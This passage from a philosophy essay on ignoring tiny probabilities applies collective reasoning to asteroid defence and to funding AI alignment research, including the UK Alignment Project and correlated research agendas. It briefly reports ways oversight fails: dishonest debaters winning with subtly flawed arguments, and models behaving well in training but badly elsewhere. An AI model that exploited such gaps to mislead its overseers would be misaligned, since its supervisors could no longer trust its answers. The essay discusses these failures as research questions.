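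The asteroid case narrowly fails to meet this definition, because launching every defence wastes $1 billion on the rare occasions when they all miss. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 100,000 defences works and nobody knows which. Each operator then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the world, whatever the others do, but ignores that chance and doesn't launch. The asteroid is therefore certain to hit, even though launching every defence would certainly have stopped it. Greaves and colleagues prove that strong collective defeat cannot happen to people who hold the same beliefs, value outcomes in the same way and maximise expected utility.

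Kosonen describes another version for people who ignore improbable outcomes instead of improbable states. In this version, many asteroids are each unlikely to hit, and each operator can stop only one. If there are 100,000 asteroids and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is about 99.3%. But an operator who considers only the asteroid she can stop will ignore it, because it is so unlikely to hit.

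Tail discounting does somewhat better with the single asteroid. A tail discounter who expects to launch alone ignores her 1 in 20,000 chance of success, because it falls within the best 1 in 10,000 of the ranking. If she expects two others to launch, her launch raises the chance of survival from just under 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 20,000, and she counts the increase. If everyone else launches, the remaining 0.7% chance of a collision is much larger than the portion she ignores at the bottom of the ranking, so she counts her 1 in 3 million reduction in full. Tail discounters therefore face a coordination problem, since all of them will launch if each expects at least two others to, but none will if each expects to be alone. State discounters will not launch even if they are sure that everyone else will.

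### Lowering the threshold or adding up the chances

Kosonen's remedy is Collective Difference-Making, the principle that people should consider others' choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference.

Parfit gives an example that supports a similar view. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and that each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, the world would run this risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 63%. Parfit concludes that no chance is too small to count if the stakes are very high or if people take it very many times. A discounter can accept his point about repeated chances by adding them up, but has to reject his point about high stakes, since it would oblige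 Pascal to pay the mugger.

On one of two readings of Kosonen's principle, each operator lowers her threshold until the dilemma disappears. If all 100,000 are to launch, the threshold has to be about 1 in 3 million. Lowering it only to 1 in 25,000 would not be enough, because an operator would then launch only if she expected fewer than about 4,500 others to do so. About that many would launch, and Earth would have only a 20% chance of survival.

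The right threshold would also depend on how many other people happened to face the same choice. With 200,000 defences, the threshold would have to be no higher than about 1 in 440 million for everyone to launch. Cibinel objects that thresholds that vary with context fail to rule out offers of enormous rewards, and this objection applies here too.

On the other reading, the operators add up their chances and apply the threshold to the total. Since the total is 99.3%, none of them discounts. Monton and Nicholas Smith recommend this approach for one person's choices over time, and this reading extends it to a group. Adding up chances does not help Pascal's mugger, because he either has magic powers or lacks them. Kosonen points out that even if a vast number of people paid him, the chance that any of them would get the reward would remain tiny.

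An operator can count her own chance when the chances are added up, but she should not claim a share of the group's success. In Parfit's example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person who joins them might claim a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives, but the other four would have saved all the miners without her. If she can save ten people somewhere else, she should do that instead. An operator's equal share of the expected benefit is about 79,000 lives, but if everyone else launches, her own launch adds only 2,700 expected lives saved, so she would do more good by saving 5,000 people for certain.

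### Reasons to join in

An operator who launches still has almost no effect on what happens, so she needs some reason to care what the group can do. Kosonen considers four possible justifications. One comes from the philosopher Alexander Dietz, who holds that groups, like individuals, can have reasons to make things better, even if their members have never coordinated and never will. The operators as a group have a reason to stop the asteroid, but this affects an individual operator only if it also gives her a reason to do her part. That is plausible if the others are doing theirs, but if she knows that nobody else will launch, she hardly has a part to do.

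Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, argues that someone can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. A voter whose candidate wins by thousands of votes has still helped to elect her. On this view, an act can help if three things are undecided or possible when the person acts:

- The result may or may not happen.
- Whether it happens may depend partly on whether enough people act.
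- Enough people may or may not act.

These conditions give an operator a reason to launch only while she is unsure about the others. Kosonen also doubts that Nefsky would apply the account to the asteroid, since each launch has its own small chance of success regardless of what the others do. A defence that misses contributes nothing to the one that hits, unlike a vote for the winner of an election, which adds to her total.

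Rule-consequentialism tells people to follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences. Kosonen presumes that these include a rule in favour of launching and a rule in favour of reducing existential risks (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). An operator who accepts this theory doesn't need to know what the others will do, but she must be willing to follow a rule because of what would happen if people generally accepted it, even when they don't.

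Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen, whether or not it causes the results she hopes for. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, only what the act causes matters. If the other operators think much as she does, her decision to launch is evidence that they will launch too. When hardly anyone else would otherwise launch, it need only be evidence of two more launches, since three together have a 3 in 20,000 chance of success. When nearly everyone is launching, her decision to hold back would have to be evidence that about 300 operators in all were holding back before the added risk reached 1 in 10,000.

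Shivani would need many more people like her. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, her gift would have to be evidence of 100 gifts of $10,000 to reach a threshold of one in a million, and evidence of 10,000 such gifts to reach Buffon's threshold. She cannot count gifts that she would expect whatever she decided. Kosonen mentions an argument by MacAskill and others that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should usually follow evidential decision theory, because more is at stake under it when many similar people are choosing. But this argument gives a donor no reason to count the group's chance if her decision is only weak evidence of what others will decide.

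### Who belongs to the group

Someone who adds up chances across a group has to decide who is in it. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI systems. An evidential decision theorist can reply that others count to the extent that they resemble the person choosing. Another possible answer includes only people engaged in a shared project, who, as the philosopher Christopher Kutz describes them, intend to contribute to a collective end.

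Parfit's own rule, which he devised for other cases, is that the people who together benefit someone are the smallest group whose acting differently would have removed the benefit. On average, five of the 100,000 defences would hit the asteroid. Only those five operators would have saved the Earth under this rule, and nobody could know in advance which five. The rule may be useful for giving credit afterwards, but an operator can't use it to decide whose chances to add to hers.

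Including too few people leaves some dilemmas unsolved. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and one defence that will probably miss. With 100,000 planets and a 1 in 20,000 chance of success on each, launching everywhere would save five planets on average. If the people on each planet consider only their own chance and discount it as too small, none launches and every planet is destroyed.

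Including everyone also causes problems. An operator on one of these planets should then launch if enough other planets are in danger, but not if hers is the only one, even though her defence can't affect any other planet. This violates separability, the principle that a choice between options here should not depend on what happens in places too far away to affect. And if the group is large enough, its total chance will nearly always exceed the threshold, so hardly anyone will discount.

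People who reject fanaticism may have to accept some violation of this kind anyway. Kosonen cites Wilkinson's proof that they must either violate separability or sometimes fail to prefer an option with at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Her principle therefore adds to a difficulty that discounters already face.

Nobody knows how many small chances other people face, and sometimes a discounter cannot say whether she should try to find out. Suppose an operator thinks there is a tiny probability that countless other agents face choices like hers. If she ignores that possibility, the group is small enough that she is right to ignore it, but if she counts it, the group is so large that she is right to count it. Kosonen says that many other theories also have trouble when people know so little, but concedes that the trouble may be worse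 for Collective Difference-Making.

She also leaves open whether other people have to act or merely have to be able to. This matters a great deal to an operator who expects to launch alone, because her chance of saving the Earth is 1 in 20,000, the same as if hers were the only defence. If it is enough that others could launch, the operator should pay $10,000 for a chance that she would ignore if they didn't exist. If they must launch, she may wait for them while they wait for her. Parfit's principles for similar cases require each person to believe that enough others will act. That is sensible for a group that has begun to cooperate, but it gives nobody a reason to go first.

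### An argument that covers both possibilities

Kosonen leaves these problems unsolved because she thinks that, whether or not anyone can solve them, discounting does not undermine the case for reducing existential risk. If Collective Difference-Making is right, Shivani should consider what she and other donors can do together, and together they have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the principle is wrong, discounters face Each-We Dilemmas, which in her view makes discounting itself implausible.

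Even if the principle is right, the conclusion depends on how much the donors can achieve together. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she gives the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, as an example of a group with a large enough chance of making a difference. For AI safety, she relies on the estimate that $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is only a tenth of Buffon's threshold. A donor who used that threshold could accept the principle, count everyone's gifts together and still ignore the combined reduction in risk.

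The estimate is deliberately low, however. If the risk is 10%, the same spending is enough to meet even Buffon's threshold, so this part of Kosonen's argument is fairly strong for AI. She accepts that people may be unable to do enough about some other existential risks, even together.

If the principle is wrong, Kosonen's argument depends on whether leading to an Each-We Dilemma is a fault in a theory. Parfit thought it was a fault in a moral theory, since on most views morality tells us how we should all act. He didn't think the same of a theory of individual rationality, because a prisoner who follows self-interest gets the better result for himself, given what the other prisoner does. Kosonen treats discounting as a theory of how to pursue one's aims, whatever they are, so a discounter could defend it in the same way.

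It works less well for the operators than for the prisoners. An operator who holds back keeps $10,000 but gives up a 1 in 3 million chance of saving everyone. This is better for her only if she has already decided to ignore that chance, and whether she should ignore it is what's in dispute.

Budolfson (2024) argues in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* that morality and all other interesting standards for what people ought to do sometimes defeat themselves when everyone follows them. If he is right, showing that a theory sometimes defeats itself in this way is not enough to refute it, because the alternatives do too. Kosonen could reply that some theories do so in far fewer circumstances. People who agree about the facts, share the same values and maximise expected utility can avoid strong collective defeat, according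 to the proof by Greaves and colleagues, whereas State discounters let the asteroid hit even when they agree about everything.

### A chance that no operator can choose

A commenter on a forum *Summary* of Kosonen's working paper challenges the principle itself. The commenter speaks for welfarist consequentialists, such as utilitarians, who judge acts only by how well off people end up. They decide by comparing the possible results of each option open to them and how probable those results are. An operator can either launch or hold back. The 99.3% chance of success belongs to an option she cannot choose, in which everyone launches, so the commenter asks why she should care about it.

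The commenter considers the two justifications that seem most compatible with utilitarianism and finds neither convincing. A rule-consequentialist asks what would happen if everyone followed the same procedure, but an operator cannot decide what procedure everyone else follows. If she changes her own as though she could, she could make the actual outcome worse. The commenter also cites Mendola's *Parfit on directly collectively self-defeating moral theories* (1986) for the objection that aliens or machines might harshly punish people for following their theory, whatever it was. Even consequentialism would therefore fail if a good theory must never be self-defeating in any possible situation.

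The commenter finds evidential decision theory plausible but doubts that people on Earth are similar enough for it to make much difference. It might matter more if the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain a vast number of people making nearly the same decision. The commenter thinks this is fairly likely, and so still thinks work on the far future deserves a large part of a donor's portfolio. Someone less confident about other universes would have to rely on the modest resemblance between donors on Earth.

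The objection to Kosonen's principle is a good one, but it does not justify discounting. An operator who launches lowers the probability that everyone dies. That reduction is a fact about her options, so if she cares only about how well things go, she needs a reason to ignore it. Greaves and colleagues observe that people who ignore tiny probabilities in these cases apply the discounting to the difference they make rather than to how good the outcome is. The commenter claims only that the group's chance cannot be the reason they are wrong, not that they are right.

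### Controlling the total

The strength of the welfarist objection depends on what a person can choose. Suppose that a single commander controls all 100,000 defences. She can choose to launch them all, and she can count the 99.3% chance of success without any principle about groups or any need to ask why other people's choices should matter to her. She may still be tempted to economise, because leaving 290 defences unused saves $2.9 million and adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the risk. She could then repeat the step, as the driver could with her seat belt.

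The same is true of money. The table shows three ways of dividing control over $200 million of alignment funding, again with a 10% risk:

| Who decides | Chance that the decision-maker makes a difference | Verdict with Buffon's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation with $200 million | 1 in 5,000 | Counts the chance |
| Each of five foundations with $40 million | 1 in 25,000 | Ignores it |
| Each of 20,000 donors with $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | Ignores it |

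The money could pay for the same research in all three cases. The foundation with $200 million chooses a whole portfolio, so one of its options has the 1 in 5,000 chance. A welfarist on its board can count that chance for the same reason the commander can.

The objection still fully applies to the small donor. Her gift does not change what other people give, so the group's 1 in 5,000 chance is irrelevant to her decision. Paying into a common fund doesn't help her either. The fund's manager can choose among whole portfolios and count the total, but her contribution still adds only 1 in 100 million.

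Donors who can communicate could change what each gift does by drawing up a pledge that takes effect only if all 20,000 of them sign. Once the other 19,999 have signed, the last donor's signature releases the whole $200 million, giving her a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Parfit discusses conditional promises of this kind as a way out of similar dilemmas. State discounters could easily believe that the others would otherwise keep their money, since none of them would give it on her own. But a single refusal cancels the pledge. If a donor thinks the others have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of all signing, her own chance of preventing a catastrophe falls to 1 in 5 million.

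The five foundations are in a better position, although none of them controls the total. A foundation that takes the others' spending as fixed has only a 1 in 25,000 chance of making a difference. But five organisations can meet, follow one another's grants and offer to match them. If one foundation's commitment would persuade two others to spend $40 million each as well, its decision adds $120 million and has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of making a difference. A welfarist can count the extra grants because they are effects of her foundation's choice. If the other two were going to give anyway, the three would still spend $120 million on the same research, but her foundation's decision would add only its own $40 million, and she would ignore the 1 in 25,000 chance.

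## A fund of many alignment projects

When five foundations spend separately, each controls only part of the total. If they pay into one fund instead, its manager can choose a whole portfolio and count what the grants achieve together. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, set up such a fund, the Alignment Project, which began with over £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year.

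By February 2026 more backers had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications by 466 institutions in 42 countries. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the Alignment Project, and the average was about £450,000. UK AISI planned a second round for the summer, but the fund's website later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

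The projects differ widely. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* sets out two aims: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a £5.6 million contribution, lists topics from computational complexity and cryptography to game theory and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit building "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Another pays economists to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and a third supports a training method with more predictable results.

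If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, the average grant has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the whole fund has about a 1 in 28,000 chance. Someone with a threshold of one in a million would ignore the grant but count the fund. The fund's figure is 60 times the grant's, which assumes that the grants' chances add up, and they do not always do so.

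### Adding up independent chances

To keep the sums simple, suppose that a catastrophe is otherwise certain and that any one successful project would prevent it. If each of *n* projects has a probability *p* of success and the projects are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This never exceeds *np*, the average number of successes. The average counts a case with three successes three times, while the chance of at least one success counts it only once. When *p* is tiny, two projects hardly ever succeed together, so the two figures are almost equal. For 60 projects they are:

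| Each project's chance | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.000006 | 6 in a million |

Small bets add up to a good chance of success only if their number is comparable to 1/*p*, where *p* is each project's chance of success. An even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/*p* projects. That is 693 projects if *p* is 1 in 1,000, which is imaginable, but 6.9 million if *p* is 1 in 10 million. Funding 6.9 million projects at the Alignment Project's average grant would cost about £3 trillion.

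A fund can pass a probability threshold even if none of its projects would pass alone. Sixty projects at 1 in 10 million have a combined chance of 6 in a million, which is above a threshold of one in a million. But the fund would still almost certainly achieve nothing, so a donor who simply dislikes long shots has no more reason to support the fund than to support one of its projects.

The limit *np* holds even if the projects are not independent. A fund reaches it exactly when no two of its projects could both succeed, for example because they test rival theories and at most one theory is true. With 60 projects at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success would then be 6%, compared with 5.8% if the projects were independent. A funder of long shots therefore gains very little by choosing projects that rule out each other's success, but she can lose a great deal if her projects tend to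 succeed or fail together.

### Sixty projects and one premise

They are worse if all 60 projects need the same premise. Let the premise have a 1 in 500 probability of being true, and let each project succeed half the time if it is. Each project still has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so nobody who examined the grants singly would notice a difference. But if *q* is the probability of the premise and *r* is each project's chance of success when it holds, the chance of at least one success is

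*q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ].

This probability cannot exceed *q*, however large *n* is. With 60 projects it is 0.2%, compared with 5.8% for independent projects. The average number of successes is still 0.06, but in 499 cases out of 500 no project succeeds, and in the remaining case about 30 do. A funder who found 30 successes 30 times as useful as one would not mind this, but if one success is enough to prevent the catastrophe, the other 29 add nothing.

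Since the projects in an agenda share their main assumptions, spreading money among them does little to reduce the risk that all of them fail. The next table divides the same 60 projects into agendas, each with its own independent premise:

| How the 60 projects are divided | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 agenda of 60 projects | 0.2% |
| 6 agendas of 10 | 1.2% |
| 30 agendas of 2 | 4.4% |
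| 60 agendas of 1 | 5.8% |

Scalable oversight is a real agenda with a premise of this kind. Its researchers want AI systems to help people supervise other systems that are too capable for people to check unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of UK AISI, told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which people played the debaters and argued over physics problems. Dishonest debaters found they could win with a long, complicated argument containing a flaw neither side could locate. Irving says the same problem can produce wrong answers in any scalable oversight method and that nobody has a good solution. A funder could pay ten teams to improve debate in different ways, and all ten might still depend on somebody solving that problem.

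The eleventh project in an agenda can be worth much less than its own chance of success suggests. If an agenda's premise has a 1 in 500 chance of being true and the agenda already has ten projects, another one with the usual 1 in 1,000 chance of success raises the chance of at least one success by only 1 in a million. A project in a separate agenda with a 1 in 10,000 chance would raise that chance about 100 times as much. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that research should often favour techniques that fail under unusual conditions over more reliable techniques that fail when the others do.

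### What different agendas have in common

Dung and Mai discuss safeguards that protect the same AI system. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they fail under exactly the same conditions, that chance is 10%, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

They compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see which case is closer to reality. They find that six could fail if AI systems carry over the wrong lessons from alignment training, for instance by behaving well in training and badly elsewhere. Four could fail if AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. The same four could also fail if checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Those four are debate and three methods that train a system on feedback from people, from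 another AI system or from a weaker supervisor.

Scientist AI is the one technique that avoids the problem with training, because it is meant to have no goals that could turn out wrong. But Dung and Mai expect it to perform worse than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so it will help only if developers accept the weaker performance. They think publicly funded programmes are better placed than companies to pursue it, which is some support for the Alignment Project's grant to LawZero.

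They call their analysis exploratory, and it does not measure how strongly the failures are correlated. Two techniques may both fail once AI systems are capable enough, but one might fail much later than the other. Still, their comparison shows that a fund can't establish that its projects would fail independently by counting academic disciplines. A cognitive scientist and a complexity theorist may both be assuming that AI systems that behave well in training will also behave well in untested situations.

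Irving doubts that it will. In the interview, he recalls a model called Sparrow, which his team at DeepMind had trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but would write racist poems. He expects a much larger change when AI systems surpass human ability, since all the present evidence comes from weaker systems. The Sparrow example shows how a premise could fail for many projects at once. It is only one old anecdote, though, so it can't show how superintelligent systems will behave, and better models may generalise better.

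Two further premises are that the results arrive before the dangerous system does and that its developer uses them. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and other members of the Alignment Project's team helped to found in 2026, thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. It also says that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how the largest AI systems work. For that to happen, Irving says, outside researchers would have to show, by a proof or a small experiment, that one algorithm works and another doesn't, and a company would then have to reproduce the result on its own systems and scale it up.

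A shared premise matters more the less likely it is. A fund might support 60 projects that each have an independent 1 in 50 chance of technical success, but can help only if the results arrive in time and developers use them. If this shared premise has a 1 in 20 chance of holding, each project again has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall. The fund then keeps most of the benefit of funding many approaches. Its chance of success is 3.5%, compared with 5.8% for fully independent projects and 0.2% for projects that share a 1 in 500 premise.

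The projects also share the premise that a catastrophe would happen without intervention. If the risk of that is 10%, the 3.5% chance falls to 0.35%, and if the risk is 0.1%, the chance falls to 1 in 29,000.

A fund can protect itself against the failure of some of these premises better than others. OpenAI says it wanted to support "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI systems grow. Grants in new fields may achieve that, but they don't make results arrive sooner or make companies adopt them. Diversifying against those two risks would not show up in a list of research topics. A fund worried about timing would need some projects that could finish within a year, and one worried about adoption would need to spend money persuading developers or governments.

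### Paying the same mugger again

Independence also determines whether repetition can justify long shots. Monton argues that people live only once, and not long enough to repeat a fanatical gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. "Repeated enough times, even fanatical choices will pay off eventually," Wilkinson writes, though he does not consider the reply decisive.

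Kosonen points out that this is true only if the chances are independent enough. If a quadrillion people each pay a different mugger, and each mugger independently has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of having magic powers, the chance that at least one person gets the reward is about 63%. If they all pay the same mugger, the chance is still one in a quadrillion. Every payment depends on his honesty, and he would reward everyone if he could, so payments after the first don't raise the chance that somebody wins.

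Even without a mugger, repeating a gamble many times can leave the chance of ever winning negligible. Kosonen's thesis opens with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every 50 years for the next billion years. Tails means 50 years of agony for everyone on Earth, while heads means an immense number of happy planets. Pascal accepts every time because the prize is large enough to make each toss worthwhile in expectation. But the coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in all 20 million tosses is one in Graham's number, which has too many digits to write down.

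Alignment grants are a little like payments to one mugger. Superintelligent AI will probably have only one first arrival, so every grant depends on the same facts about how dangerous that AI is and what its developers do. Wilkinson's countless decisions therefore do not amount to countless separate chances here. But the premises that the grants share are far more likely than the mugger's story. If the risk is 10% and research has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving in time and being used, those premises have a combined probability of 1 in 200. No amount of research funding could raise the chance of success above that unless it changed the premises, but 1 in 200 is still 50 times Buffon's threshold. Pascal's reply to the mugger therefore gives a funder no reason to think that her grants cannot add up to a chance above the threshold.

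### When every part has to work

The discussion so far has assumed that one success is enough, but sometimes a fund needs several. Resolution gives an example from its own work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. The theory might show when to intervene in a system's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight might supply that target. If both results are necessary, funding only one achieves nothing.

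If *n* independent projects must all succeed and each has probability *p* of success, the chance that they all do is *p*ⁿ. For two projects with a 1 in 10 chance each, it is 1 in 100. For ten projects with a 1 in 2 chance each, it is 1 in 1,024. Sixty projects would each need a 99% chance to have about a 55% chance of all succeeding.

When a plan needs every project to succeed, a shared premise is an advantage. Two independent projects with a 1 in 1,000 chance each will both succeed once in a million times. If both instead depend on the same 1 in 500 premise, and each independently succeeds half the time when it is true, both will succeed once in 2,000 times. A funder who needs every part of a plan should choose parts that are likely to succeed or fail together. This is bad advice for a funder choosing alternatives, who needs only one of them to succeed.

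Most real portfolios probably contain both kinds of project. Suppose a safe system needs one result from each of two fields, and every project has an independent 1 in 10 chance of producing its field's result. With one project in each field, the chance of getting both results is 1%. With two in each, the chance of getting a given field's result rises to 19%, and the chance of getting both is 3.6%. Doubling the budget more than triples the chance of success, so the second pair of grants is worth more than the first.

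Resolution uses this kind of interaction to argue for putting many lines of research in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will exchange few ideas before it arrives. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has accepted the argument and funded Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full sum is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

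Giving the money to one organisation requires further assumptions. Resolution calls its portfolio a set of bets "all of which could fail", but it expects most of its impact to come from automating research with AI, and it is not confident that automation will work in time. If it doesn't, every line of research suffers. However, Resolution also says that a team that hits an obstacle can warn the others before they reach it. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is hard to say whether $160 million is better spent on one organisation or on a few hundred separate grants. The choice should depend largely on whether the projects are alternatives to one another or parts of one solution.

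### A hopeless grant in a sound fund

A fund manager who applies his threshold only to the whole portfolio may let in projects that he would never accept alone.

Suppose a manager with a threshold of one in a million runs the Alignment Project, which has a 1 in 28,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. He adds a 61st grant of £450,000 for a project with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing one. The fund's total chance barely changes and stays above the threshold, so the threshold gives him no reason to refuse the grant.

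Ordinary cost-effectiveness rules out the project. Even if success would save all 8 billion people alive, the project saves less than a ten-billionth of a life in expectation, while bed nets would save about 150 lives for the same money. The manager also had more than 700 unsuccessful applicants, and almost any of them would have been a better choice. UK AISI's reviewers judged every application on criteria such as feasibility and the team's ability, which would normally keep hopeless projects out without a threshold for the chance of averting a catastrophe.

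Expected value won't rule out a hopeless project if the promised payoff is large enough. One example is a grant for the positronium research in Dyson's Wager, with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of creating 10⁴⁰ blissful lives. The manager would ignore this grant on its own, but in a fund that has already passed his threshold, he counts it in full, at an expected 10²⁰ lives. That is more than the other 60 grants put together, at least on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure of 10¹⁴ future people. He would then spend as much as he could on positronium, and his threshold would not have prevented fanaticism.

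He can avoid this by adding up only the chances of similar results, in the spirit of Monton's rule about similar choices. Together, the 60 alignment grants have a large enough chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so he counts that result. Their combined chance doesn't count toward the positronium result, which has to pass the threshold separately and fails.

This repair is harder to apply when a researcher says her method would prevent the catastrophe and also make the future 10³⁰ times larger. The manager could count the catastrophe and ignore the larger future, since the fund has a fair chance of affecting only the catastrophe. That seems right, but it requires him to decide which parts of an outcome belong together, so he also faces Cibinel's dilemma about grouping improbable outcomes.

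### Sixty grants removed one at a time

A threshold on the portfolio also gives the manager no reason to keep any particular grant. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the fund supports 60 independent projects, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 6 in 10,000, so the fund passes. It would still pass if he dropped any one of them, and he would save £450,000.

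He can keep removing projects until 11 are left, since the fund still passes with 11 but just fails with ten. If he considers only whether the fund passes, he will treat ten projects as no better than none. He will also have no reason to pay for more than 11, although the other 49 provide four-fifths of the chance of success.

An obvious repair is a marginal test, which asks how much the fund's chance would fall without a given grant. The manager drops the grant if the fall is below his threshold, then repeats the test on what remains. How well this works depends on how the projects are related. With the same threshold of 1 in 10,000, it gives these results:

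| Projects | Chance with all of them | Fall after dropping the first | What the marginal test leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 independent, 1 in 100,000 each | 0.06% | 1 in 100,000 | Nothing |
| 60 with one 1 in 500 premise, half succeeding if it is true | 0.2% | Almost zero | 4 projects, with a 0.19% chance |
| 10 that must all succeed, even chances each | 0.1% | 1 in 1,024 | All 10 |

The test does very well when the projects share a premise. It removes 56 redundant projects and keeps 94% of the chance of success for a fifteenth of the cost. It is also right to keep all ten projects when the plan needs every one of them. But it eliminates the fund of independent projects, whose combined chance of success is six times the threshold. Those projects were not redundant, since each added almost exactly its own chance to the total.

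To find out what a group of grants does, the manager has to imagine removing the whole group. He can't rely on adding up the falls for the individual grants and comparing the sum with his threshold. The sum is about right for the independent projects, but it is ten times the true chance for the ten that must all succeed, because every project gets credit for the whole result, and it is practically zero for the 60 with a shared premise.

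He could keep a running total of the chance he has given up and stop when it reaches the threshold, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests for car trips. In the independent case, this lets him drop 10 grants and keep 50. But the result depends on where he starts, as it did for the drivers. If he begins with an empty fund and considers one grant at a time, he never adds the first.

### Testing each agenda

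Applying the threshold to each agenda seems a sensible compromise. It would exclude a hopeless agenda from a sound fund, and it would not reject a good agenda merely because the fund had divided it into small grants. If all the projects in an agenda depend on a premise whose probability is below the threshold, adding more projects cannot raise the agenda's probability of success above it, so the manager can reject them all without examining each one.

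However, applying the threshold to each agenda penalises a fund for diversifying. Suppose 60 projects all need one premise with a probability of 1 in 8,000, and each succeeds half the time if it is true. They form a single agenda, and the chance that at least one project succeeds is very nearly 1 in 8,000, so the agenda passes a threshold of 1 in 10,000. If each project instead needs a separate, equally unlikely premise, there are 60 agendas, each with a 1 in 16,000 chance of success, and all of them fail. Yet the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 270, 30 times higher than for the agenda that passed.

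The manager would also have to decide where one agenda ends and the next begins. Resolution lists Scientist AI under scalable oversight, together with debate. Dung and Mai place it in a separate category, safety by design, because it departs from the usual way of building AI systems. Both classifications are reasonable, since LawZero's design has one component check another's hypotheses, much as a debater would, and also aims to remove the goals that make oversight necessary. If funding depends on a project's category, an applicant can improve her chances by choosing how to classify her project.

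Grouping projects by agenda is more useful for estimating a fund's chance of success than for deciding whether to ignore that chance. The manager needs to know which projects share a premise, because adding up their separate chances would overstate the fund's. Once he has a good estimate for the fund, he can apply his threshold to it. He can then compare what each grant adds to that chance with the best other use of the money, without discounting the grant's contribution for being small.

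This combination handles both problems fairly well, provided he counts only similar results. At a 10% risk, the average Alignment Project grant has a 1 in 1.7 million chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive. He keeps it because it saves about 4,800 lives in expectation, compared with 150 for bed nets. He drops the project with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance because it adds almost nothing. He also stops funding new projects in an agenda with one improbable premise when they add less than the money could do elsewhere.

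He has to accept that the same grant can be worth making inside the fund and not outside it, even though only the size of the budget differs. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% risk, Coefficient Giving could count the 1 in 6,250 chance that its $160 million buys at the proportional rate, while the Alignment Project would have to ignore its own 1 in 28,000 chance. If the two had pooled their money, their combined chance would have been about 1 in 5,100, and the same 60 grants would have passed the threshold.

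## Rethink Priorities' tools for donors who round down

Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, has built software that can apply a probability threshold to a whole portfolio. The group calls probability discounting "rounding down". Its Portfolio Builder, released in 2024, divides a donor's budget among global health, animal welfare and work to reduce existential risk.

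The donor sets a budget and answers a short quiz about each cause. Her answers determine how much good the first $1,000 does, how quickly the returns diminish, and how likely the money is to help, do nothing or backfire. The software measures good in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life. It turns her answers into a distribution of possible results with three peaks, one for success, one around zero and one for harm. She then chooses a rule for scoring these results, and the software finds the budget split with the highest score.

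A donor who maximises expected value usually gives most of her budget to existential risk, and often all of it. In one example, a donor is optimistic about health and animals and pessimistic about the chance that existential risk projects succeed, but thinks success would be extremely valuable. She would give everything to existential risk if she maximised expected value, but a modest aversion to making no difference would lead her to split the money between health and animals instead.

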